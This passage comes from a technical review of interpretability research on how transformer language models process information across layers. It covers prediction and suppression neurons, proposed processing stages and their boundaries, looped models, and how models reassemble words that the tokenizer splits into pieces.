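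| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for the other 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron that raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. They also found a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron that raises the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowers those of all other tokens.

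The researchers examined five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random training seed. In all five, prediction neurons became more common after about the midpoint of the network, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. To check whether GPT-2's tied embeddings caused this pattern, they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and found largely the same results.

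Lad and colleagues applied the classification to all 16 of their models. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the model, and their number peaked at about 85% of its depth. The logit lens's reading approached the final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were increasing. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the proportions in GPT-2 and Pythia. The older Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons, and its lens readings converged more slowly. These models also differ in training data, so the comparison cannot show that more prediction neurons make a model better.

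The two curves are also less independent than they look, because both depend on W_U. Suppose a model forms its prediction early in other coordinates and rotates it into the output coordinates after the midpoint. The logit lens would start to work at that point, and neurons would start to look like prediction neurons because their output vectors would now line up with rows of W_U. Both curves would then show when the coordinates changed, even though the model had formed the prediction earlier.

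Lad and colleagues call the stage "ensembling" because many neurons affect the same tokens. In statistics, an ensemble combines several imperfect estimators to get a better estimate than a single one would give. Gurnee and colleagues had noticed that a neuron that suppresses years fires far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970". They suspect that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Several neurons that raise or lower the probability of a year, each with partly independent errors, could together estimate that probability well.

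To test this idea, Lad and colleagues picked 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL that strongly raise or lower the likelihood of tokens ending in "-ing". They gave the model 24-token passages, half of which ended in an "-ing" token. They then trained linear probes to predict whether the last token would end in "-ing" from the neurons' activations at the token before it. They trained one probe on each neuron, and others on progressively larger groups, starting with the most accurate neurons.

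The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. A neuron that lowers the probability of "-ing" tokens can be a good sign that one is coming, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues saw for year tokens. Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model.

The result is compatible with ensembling but does not establish it, because a probe with many inputs will usually beat a probe with one, even if the model never combines those inputs in the same way. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the researchers trained the probe to answer a yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

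Removing neurons tests their importance more directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes doing this to universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, while doing the same to other neurons changed them very little. Gurnee and colleagues had classified almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium as prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But the early universal neurons seemed to matter most when removed, so the experiment isn't evidence that the late ones are especially important.

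### Residual sharpening

In roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. The MLPs also write their longest vectors there in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a clean-up, in which the model lowers the scores of candidate tokens that have become less likely and removes features that would only add noise to the prediction.

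The researchers tested the idea by running some layers twice. For example, a five-layer block starting at layer 5 ran in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9, after which the model continued as usual. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating them at 80 to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores.

The sharpening hypothesis predicts lower entropy, but other processes would also lower it. If late layers only raised the correct token's score and suppressed nothing, applying their updates twice would still widen the gap between that token and the others, which would lower the entropy. Duplicating or deleting only the suppression neurons would test their role better.

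Some late neurons also make the prediction less sharp. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with a long output vector almost at right angles to the rows of W_U, so it hardly changes any token's score directly. But it makes the stream's vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and shrinks every score. In the earlier example, halving the scores of 4, 1 and 2.5 would lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.79 to 0.59 without changing the order of the tokens. When the researchers forced this neuron to fire more strongly, entropy rose and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, and found others that lower entropy.

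The abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 calls the last stage "residual calibration" instead of "residual sharpening". Calibration means raising or lowering a model's confidence to match how often it is right. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, likewise describe a phase in the upper layers that corrects the model's confidence. The NeurIPS abstract also presents the four stages as a hypothesis, whereas the manuscript calls them a framework.

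### Ensembling as an explanation of robustness

Lad and colleagues use ensembling to explain why models still work after a layer is deleted. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so training can build many short paths through the model that contribute to the same prediction, and if one path fails, the others still provide most of it.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for quantitative evidence of this. They consider three ways a model could use its depth. Layers could build increasingly abstract features from the output of earlier ones, take small steps along a smooth path, or make separate, noisy estimates of much the same correction, so that the errors partly cancel.

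In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers each turned the residual stream's vector by nearly a right angle, while most layers in between turned it by similar small angles. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned it by smaller angles, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If extra layers built more abstract features, one would expect them to add new kinds of steps instead of making all steps smaller. The updates of neighbouring layers also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path.

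Averaging also predicts how depth should affect a model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes. If n layers make independent errors with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n. Near the best possible prediction, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by limited depth should shrink as 1/n. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a series of models of different sizes, and found that this part shrinks as 1/n^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

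That is consistent with averaging, but a smooth path can produce a similar curve. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a smooth process, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 later. They therefore base their case for averaging in real models on both the loss and the fact that the updates point in unrelated directions.

These results support ensembling across nearly all the middle layers, whereas Lad and colleagues place it mainly in the second half. Their own swap experiments complicate the case for ensembling there. MLPs in the second half mostly kept their usual output when moved, and wrote in directions nearly at right angles to those of their neighbours, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign of specialization. Layers that repeat each other's corrections should write in similar directions, unless the part they share is small compared with their individual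 errors.

### Why surviving a deletion does not show a shared function

Suppose ten middle layers do different jobs, each handling a different tenth of all tokens, with one dealing with years, another with names, and so on. Deleting any one layer would still leave 90% of the predictions intact, which is within the range that Lad and colleagues found. Swapping neighbouring layers would do no harm, because no layer needs another's result.

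Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested whether the middle layers of Llama-2-7B are interchangeable. The model's performance declined gradually when they skipped a run of middle layers, and more slowly when they ran those layers in reverse or random order. When they replaced the run with copies of the centre layer, performance quickly fell to the level of random guessing. If the layers were interchangeable, replacing them with copies should have hurt performance no more than skipping them, so Sun and colleagues concluded that middle layers perform different functions.

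However, copying the centre layer means its update is added many times, which could push the stream to values that later layers did not receive in training. Lad and colleagues' repeated blocks did not cause such a collapse, but they ran each layer only one extra time. The copying experiment is therefore good evidence against identical layers, but it does not rule out partial overlap.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the middle layers must share a representation, since they can use each other's output in almost any order. Robustness alone cannot settle this either. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tested Mamba, a language model without attention, on completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers repeatedly removed whichever layer mattered least, and could remove about half of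 the layers with little loss of accuracy. They found similar robustness in GPT-2 small. They point out that this could mean the model uses one set of coordinates throughout, has separate spaces at the beginning, middle and end, or has layers that work with several spaces at once.

How robust a model looks also depends on the task. Sun and colleagues found that skipping or reordering layers lowered scores most on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and ARC, a set of science questions. When they ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged the outputs, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Layers run in parallel cannot use each other's results, so mathematical problems seem to require some steps in a fixed order.

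*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports an even larger gap between tasks in Falcon-H1, which combines attention with another mechanism for carrying information forward. Removing all attention from the middle third of the layers reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 0.568 to 0.441, and reduced the score on GSM8K to zero.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the answers. If a damaged model has an independent 95% chance of preserving each token, it will reproduce only 0.6% of 100-token answers word for word (0.95^100). Many of the changed answers would still be correct, but a wrong digit early in a calculation usually makes the rest wrong. The 72 to 95% that Lad and colleagues measured on single tokens is therefore compatible with much heavier losses on tasks that need long answers.

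### The two halves of a model

The four stages suggest a rough symmetry, in which the first half of the model turns tokens into features and the second half turns features back into tokens. Several measurements change near the midpoint. Probes for word sense peak there, prediction neurons start to appear, and the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction. In the swap experiments, the similarity between a moved layer and the one it replaced drops sharply at about the same depth. The large turns that Liu and colleagues measured in the first and last layers also fit a model that leaves token coordinates at the start and returns to them at the end.

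The two halves are asymmetric, however. Lad and colleagues found attention to nearby tokens in the early layers and large MLP outputs in the final ones. The first layer was indispensable in every model they tested, while swapping GPT-2's last two layers barely reduced its performance.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) removed a layer's contribution and measured how much the later layers' computations changed. Early layers had a strong influence, and layers in the second half had little. The second half also had little effect on predictions at later positions in the text. The first half therefore produces results that the rest of the model builds on, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current position.

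Looped models, which run the same stack of layers several times before predicting a token, show whether the stages depend on absolute depth. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, using a related three-stage division. In Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch, each pass through the stack resembled a complete run through an ordinary Llama model. Looped versions of existing models kept the stages of the originals, and the loop repeated the middle ones.

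Ouro has no separate layers for producing the output, so every pass ends close to a prediction. Within each later pass, the accuracy of the logit lens fell and then rose, evidently because the early layers moved the vector out of the output coordinates and the later layers moved it back. The same layers did this on each pass, so the stages in Ouro depend on position within the loop rather than distance from the input.

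Huginn, another looped model, did not match any ordinary model the researchers knew of. They attribute this to Huginn normalizing the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the very large values that typically drive the stages. To test this explanation, they removed the MLP that creates these values from an ordinary model, and its stages changed too. The stages are therefore common, but stacking transformer layers does not necessarily produce them.

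### Averages and individual tokens

Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. They also say they did not isolate what causes the differences between model families, such as GPT-2's tolerance for a layer swap at the end.

Their curves are averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may take different paths. Suppose half of all tokens switch abruptly from features to a prediction at layer 10, and the other half at layer 20. The average would show an intermediate state lasting ten layers, although no token was ever in it. Averaging can also blur a sharp boundary if it occurs at a different depth for each token. This is a practical concern, because Lys and colleagues found that tokens in the same passage shifted towards the next token at different layers.

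Some tokens seem to skip the middle stages almost entirely. Liu and colleagues sorted tokens in Pythia-410M by how much each layer changed their vectors. The middle layers all made similar small changes to the vectors of 99.6% of tokens but barely changed those of the other 0.4%. The tokens the researchers checked in this smaller group were the first tokens of documents.

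## How many stages there are and whether their boundaries are real

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. Others count two or three and put the boundaries at different depths. Anthropic's 2026 work on the J-space, for example, describes sensory, workspace and motor bands. Each group may have found part of a real structure. It's also possible that a model changes gradually from input to output, and that the stages are just names for parts of that change.

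### What would make a stage more than a label

Researchers call the gradual view iterative inference. In its simplest form, every layer makes the same kind of small correction to the same prediction. If each layer of a 30-layer model removed 10% of the remaining distance to the final prediction, 35% of the distance would be left after 10 layers, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30. Layer 5 and layer 25 would be doing the same job, even if one labelled the three thirds of the model "guessing", "refining" and "finishing". The evidence from Liu and colleagues that most layers average out each other's errors fits this view.

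If stages are real, several independent measurements should change at the same depth. Measurements that follow mathematically from one another count only once. Removing or altering a layer should also have different effects on either side of the boundary. The boundary should recur in models from different developers, since a single model could show an abrupt change by accident. It should also appear with different lenses or, better, without one, because a logit lens can start to work at a depth where only the coordinates of the representation change.

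The two views are compatible, because a model could refine its prediction gradually within a stage and still switch to a different kind of work at the boundary.

### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies locally, and it can be measured without a lens. Points on a rolled-up sheet of paper have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two. The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so r must increase by a factor of 2^(1/d) to include twice as many neighbours. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten.

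*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied a method based on such ratios to five models from different families, each with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. The researchers ran 20-token passages through the models and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 and had a clear peak. In four models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

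The peak seems to come from processing language. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and in Pythia it grew over the course of training. What the vectors contain also changed at the peak. Probes for grammar and meaning did poorly before it and fairly well from the peak onward, as did simple classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. Passages that were close together at the peak had not been so at the input. The vectors at the peak in one model also predicted those at the peak in another.

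This is good evidence that something changes in the first half of most models, although it comes from observations without interventions. The exact edges matter less, because the method used to place them would give any hump two edges. Cheng and colleagues put the end of the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, and the beginning at an earlier layer of about the same height. They did not analyse the smaller second peak that most of the models had near the end.

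### Mixing, compression and refinement

In the middle layers of many models, most attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses this behaviour to divide a model into three phases. Early layers (0 to 20% of depth) mix information between tokens, middle layers (20 to 85%) compress it and largely stop mixing, and late layers (85 to 100%) refine the prediction.

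To measure compression, they stack the vectors at all positions of a text into one matrix. The matrix's singular values σ_j show how far it extends along each of its main directions, and each direction gets a share:

p_j = σ_j² / (sum of all σ²)

The entropy of these shares is low when one direction dominates. In the middle layers it falls sharply, and the researchers proved why. An early MLP makes the first token's vector enormously long, which they call a massive activation. Let M be the squared length of that vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the others align with it. Then:

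σ_1² ≥ M + αR

If 99 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1 and the first token's vector has length 1,000, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. Even if α is 0, a single direction then has a share of at least 99.99%.

In six models from five families, the first token's vector grew, the entropy fell and the sinks appeared at the same layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

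The compression phase therefore has a known cause and can be seen without a lens. But the entropy follows from the length, so the two are effectively one measurement. The entropy also provides very little information about the other 99 vectors in the example, which could be as varied as before. This explains how Cheng and colleagues could find unusually high dimension in many of the layers that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe as compressed. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts, so their data did not include the huge first-token vector. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps explain why linear probes work best at 25 to 75% of depth, but that would require the ordinary vectors to lose dimensions too.

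The number of phases also depends on the choice of marker. On multiple-choice questions, the logit lens's accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60% of the way through the layers, then rose sharply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not count this rise as a new phase because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there. Using accuracy as the marker would add a boundary at that point and could give four phases.

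### Early guesses and tokens that settle at different depths

Gupta and colleagues see early guesses in the tuned lens, which suggest another division, into guessing and refinement. In Pythia-6.9B, the final prediction differs from about 80% of the very common tokens that the lens shows after the first layer, and from almost all of the rare ones. But the logit lens shows no such guesses, and frequent changes don't establish that the model was guessing. A lens that always showed "the" would differ from the final prediction about 95% of the time, because "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of ordinary text.

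Their other results are a problem for any fixed boundary. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. When the model answered a factual question with a three-token name, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

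In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in models trained to reason at length. For every generated token, they recorded the first layer at which the logit lens prediction came within a set distance of the final prediction. In an example from the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often reached this point in fairly shallow layers, while results after an equals sign and the symbols of the final answer reached it in much deeper layers. A change of coordinates alone should affect all tokens at the same layer, so it can't easily explain this difference.

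Chen and colleagues also measured the share of a response's tokens that settled only in the last 15% or so of the layers. Responses with a higher share tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four benchmarks. Response length had an average correlation of −0.59 with accuracy. Each correlation came from only five groups of responses, and individual results varied widely, with one as low as −0.66. Still, the depth at which a token settles seems to be related to how much work it requires.

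### Three geometric phases

The directions that a tuned lens's matrix changes most indicate where in the residual stream the lens finds information about the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) tracks these directions across the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It scores each pair of adjacent layers from 0 to 1, where 1 means their main directions span the same space and 0 means the two spaces are at right angles.

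The score rose in the early layers, levelled off and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues divided this curve into three phases, averaging 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. In their interpretation, the first phase sets up several candidate tokens, the middle phase raises one above the others, and the last phase writes it in the output coordinates. During the middle phase, the tuned lens's top token came to match the final prediction about 56% of the time, compared with 3 to 10% for the logit lens's top token. The logit lens's match rate reached 30 to 50% in the last phase.

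The method for finding the boundaries assumes much of the result. It splits the curve at the middle layer, draws a straight line between the two ends of each half, and picks the layer where the curve is farthest from the line. Every model therefore gets one boundary in each half. For example, the smooth arch y = 4x(1 − x), where x is the relative depth, has no boundaries. In the first half, the line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and the arch is farthest from it at x = 0.25. By symmetry, the other boundary is at 0.75, so the method would report phases of 25%, 50% and 25%.

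Two other measurements, neither of which depends on a lens, support the last phase better. In all eight models, the layers' updates in that phase pointed most nearly along the line of the existing residual stream, and their length grew up to tenfold. But the tuned lens's accuracy rose continuously through all three phases, as iterative inference would predict. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no interventions to test what the phases do.

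Their results on model size are more informative than the percentages:

| Phase | Layers gained per 10 added, Qwen2.5 | Layers gained per 10 added, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1 | about 3 |
| Middle | about 9 | about 6 |
| Last | 0 | about 1 |

The smooth arch would not produce this pattern, because all its phases would grow in proportion. The trends come from only a few models per family, but if they hold, percentages are a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because a final phase of six layers takes up 21% of a 28-layer model and 9% of a 64-layer one.

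### A change near the midpoint

Researchers often cite *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* as evidence against elaborate stages, but it contains some of the best evidence for a boundary. Besides the drop in layers' influence on later positions, three things changed near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B:

- The layers' updates became much shorter relative to the stream, especially those from attention.
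- The updates changed direction. In most of the first half they pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests erasing, and afterwards they pointed partly along it.

- The logit lens's prediction began to approach the final one.

Only the last of these depends on W_U. The changes are not fully independent, because a short update will have less influence on later layers. But the change in direction does not follow from the change in length. Layers in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as earlier layers did.

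Together, these measurements suggest that iterative inference describes the second half of a model better than the first. Most of them used only 10 math word problems, though the researchers repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

### Extra layers and harder problems

If deeper models perform new kinds of computation, some of their layers should have no counterpart in shallower models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tested this by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers.

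A uniform stretch would enlarge every phase, whereas Lombardo and colleagues found that the middle grew most. Still, the two findings are close. Layer 5 of the smaller model's 28 would match roughly layer 9 of the larger model's 48 under a uniform stretch, and layer 5 if the early phase had a fixed length. A broad comparison of all pairs could easily miss a difference of four layers. Both results suggest that added layers mostly extend work that shallower models already do.

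The same researchers tested whether models rely more on later layers when problems are harder. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. If only layers 10 and 50 matter, and layer 50 matters three times as much, the score is 40. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematical problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the fraction of depth models use stays about the same across model sizes and task difficulties, and that training models to reason at length did not increase it.

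Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that loose definitions of difficulty and averaging over many tokens had hidden an effect. They wrote short family stories that chain together 2 to 10 relations and end with a blank for a single word, such as "grandson". In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that models generally began moving information between tokens earlier when the chain was longer. These modest effects are evidence against a completely fixed schedule.

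Training on the task had a larger effect. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated all the weights, family relations became readable in much earlier layers, and longer chains took more layers to solve. These models moved information about family relations between tokens at all depths, including in layers that had seemed to perform detokenization, but they lost their general ability to model language. When the researchers made only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept that ability, and the answers became readable at about the same depth as before.

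The need to handle ordinary text may therefore be why the early layers are reserved for assembling words. This fits an experiment in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* in which small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

### Position or training: evidence from looped models

A looped model reuses its layers, so researchers can separate a layer's position from its weights. Blayney and colleagues measured how closely each pass resembles a full run through an ordinary model. They did this by correlating the two models' attention profiles, which show how evenly each layer spreads its attention.

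| Looped model | Comparison model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama converted to loops | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | The same design trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The converted Llama could have inherited its stages, but Parcae learned its own. Parcae's stages differ from those in older models, and the researchers attribute the difference to newer features of its architecture. Models trained similarly on text can therefore have different stages.

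A layer's position in the stack does not by itself determine its role. The developers of Ouro built a larger version by training a stack of 24 layers, duplicating it to make 48, and continuing training. Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the new stack went through the full set of stages. A layer just past the middle behaved like an early layer, evidently because it had started as a copy of one.

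Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models from scratch, scoring only the output after the fourth pass. Repeating stages formed even though nothing in this training rewarded the earlier passes for resembling an ordinary model. The researchers advise caution because the models were so small.

Stages depend on the vectors that layers receive as well as on the layers' weights. In another experiment, Blayney and colleagues varied how much of the stream carries over from one pass to the next. They trained the models with at most 16 passes and then ran them for up to 128. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same. With a factor of 1, the stream kept growing and the stages drifted, even though the weights had not changed.

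### Where the proposed boundaries agree

The table gives each boundary as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Source | Main measurement | Early boundary | Middle boundary | Late boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Layer removal, attention and neurons | Early layers, approximate | About 50% | About 90% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | About 20% (OPT: 53%) | About 63% (OPT: 72%) | None |
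| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Length of the first token's vector | 20% or earlier | None | 85% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tuned lens | None fixed | From 16 to 84%, depending on the token | None fixed |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions used by the tuned lens | 20% | None | 79% |
| *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* | Layer updates and layer removal | None | About 50% | Last few layers |
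| Curth and colleagues | Logit lens on family relations | None | About 67%, varying by family | Final layers |

Three sources put a boundary at about 20% of model depth, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because they don't all measure the same event. The massive activation and the peak in intrinsic dimension start at similar depths on average across models, but in Llama 3 8B the massive activation appears in the first layer, while the peak starts around layer 6 or 7.

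The change at about 50% depth has broader support. It appears in the length and direction of updates, in the effect of removing layers, and in the neurons that Lad and colleagues classified. The rise in multiple-choice accuracy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured starts at a similar depth, although they drew no boundary there. Lombardo and colleagues could hardly have found a boundary at the midpoint, because their method uses the middle layer as an endpoint for both of its lines.

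Estimates of where the final stage begins range from 79 to 90% of the way through the model, but several groups have observed, without using a lens, that the last layers write unusually large updates. If this stage has a roughly fixed number of layers, as Lombardo and colleagues found, it should start at a higher percentage in deeper models.

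## Words and names that the tokenizer does not contain

The proposed function of a model's early stage, wherever it ends, is to merge word pieces. If this stage turns "northeastern" or "Eiffel Tower" into a single item, the middle layers contain something that has no row in W_U. Such items form an "inner vocabulary" in the second of the term's three meanings.

The idea goes back to 2022 research on models designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. As Feucht and colleagues recount, some neurons in the early layers fired on the last token of split words, compound words and names of famous people. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, by Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), gives the example of neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". The 2022 researchers called this detokenization. In the late layers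 they found neurons that seemed to do the reverse, which they called retokenization. One fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model write "straggler" piece by piece.

A model that represents "straggler" as one item would need something like the second kind of neuron, because it can only output tokens. But "rag" may be a common continuation of "st" in certain contexts, and a neuron could learn that without representing the whole word. The researchers also chose these neurons by looking at the text that activated them most strongly. The examples suggest that some parts of a model are specific to particular words, but they can't show how many words a model handles this way.

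### What disappears at the end of a name

Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still contains "Star". They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens, with a separate probe for each layer and relative position. They then tested the probes on names in factual sentences that the model could complete correctly.

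At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers, up to about layer 10. Other tokens did not show this drop. Split words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern as names. When a name was a single token, the probes still identified the token before it almost every time. The drop was also much weaker at the first and middle tokens of longer names, so it probably isn't caused by a shortage of names in the probes' training data.

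The researchers call this token erasure, but the information may still be present. The probes were trained on ordinary text, in which most tokens don't end a name, so they would miss "Star" if the model encoded it differently after forming "Star Wars". The change matters for the inner vocabulary hypothesis because it happens selectively, at the ends of words and names.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens. A "drop" is the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token:

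score = (last token's own drop + drops for earlier tokens inside the sequence − drops for earlier tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n)

The second and third terms cover the two tokens before each position. The sentence "She likes Star Wars" can serve as an example, with invented numbers. At "Wars", the drop is 0.8 for "Wars" itself, 0.9 for "Star" and 0.1 for "likes". At "Star", it is 0.1 for "likes" and 0 for "She". "Star Wars" then scores (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0)/5 = 0.3. "Wars" alone scores (0.8 − 0.9 − 0.1)/3 = −0.07, because "Star" is now outside the sequence and its drop is subtracted.

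An algorithm divides a document into items by scoring every possible sequence and accepting the one with the highest score. It then keeps accepting the next highest that doesn't overlap with anything already accepted, until it has covered the whole text. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring items were "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass". The fragment ", and fast whole" scored near the bottom.

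The researchers ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that the algorithm had picked out more than once.

| Model | Sequences found | Share that are split words or names | Share of all split words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1,808 | 44.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 892 | 5% | 0.1% |

The Llama-2 list includes "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", but also "enn State" and "0 Women". The Llama-3 list has longer phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues connect this to Llama-3's larger vocabulary, which already contains more whole words. But the list also includes "its population was", a stock phrase in Wikipedia articles that is hardly a unit of meaning.

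No list exists of the items a model really treats as units, so words and names are only a stand-in, and nobody can say whether "its population was" is a real unit or a mistake. The score also measures more than erasure. Drops inside a three-token sequence can contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57, yet "lower case" scored 0.74. If the published scores follow the formula, the rest must come from tokens before the sequence, which became easier to read by layer 9.

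### Recovering a word from one vector

Erasure shows that something happens at the last token, but not what the vector there represents afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues tried to read the word from that vector. They mainly used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and found similar trends in three other models.

They first tested whether the model's vectors distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical beginnings at the beginning and typical endings at the end. A classifier labelled each last-token vector according to its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

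The classifier might only be detecting which tokens often occur together. To check this, the researchers used the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, and accuracy reached only 61%. They argue that co-occurrence can't explain the 89%, because these tokens co-occur just as often. This control is weaker than it looks, because many real words are still possible after "un" and "h", and a shuffled beginning may also resemble the start of a real word. Only the last token shows whether the whole sequence is familiar. The classifier's errors also seem to reflect familiarity, since it took the rare word "Unitarianism" for gibberish and the invented "nonwith" for a word.

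Kaplan and colleagues next took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". If the model merges the pieces, the vector at "ts" should resemble the vector for "cats". At each layer, they checked whether "cats" was the best match for that vector among all the rows of the input embedding matrix. The share of words that matched began to rise after layer 4, passed 80% at around layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the computation was shifting toward predicting the next token. Of all the split words, 93.2% matched in at least one layer. Each word followed 100 tokens of text, but removing that text lowered the rates only slightly.

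Misspelled words were a harder test. "Develoment", for example, reaches the model as "de", "vel" and "oment". At the best layer, about 40% of misspelled words matched the correctly spelled word. This is hard to explain with a store of frequent token sequences, unless the store also covers common misspellings or tolerates small changes.

Words that the tokenizer itself splits, such as "unhappiness" ("un", "h", "appiness"), have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes, which inserts one of the model's own vectors into a new prompt. They put the vector from the last token, "appiness", in place of the X in "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64% of words. For 22.6% of words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

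This is the most direct evidence that a single vector can stand for a word with no token of its own. It also qualifies the idea of erasure, since the spelling is still recoverable at layers where linear probes become less able to detect it. However, the model could also write out the three pieces if the vector only stored them side by side. Repeating the experiment with nonwords would help separate the two explanations. If the model could repeat "nonwith" equally well, success would not require a stored word. The 22.6% of words that the model failed to repeat are ambiguous too. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon, but the repetition prompt could also fail on a vector that the model uses without difficulty in its original context.

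### Gathering the pieces

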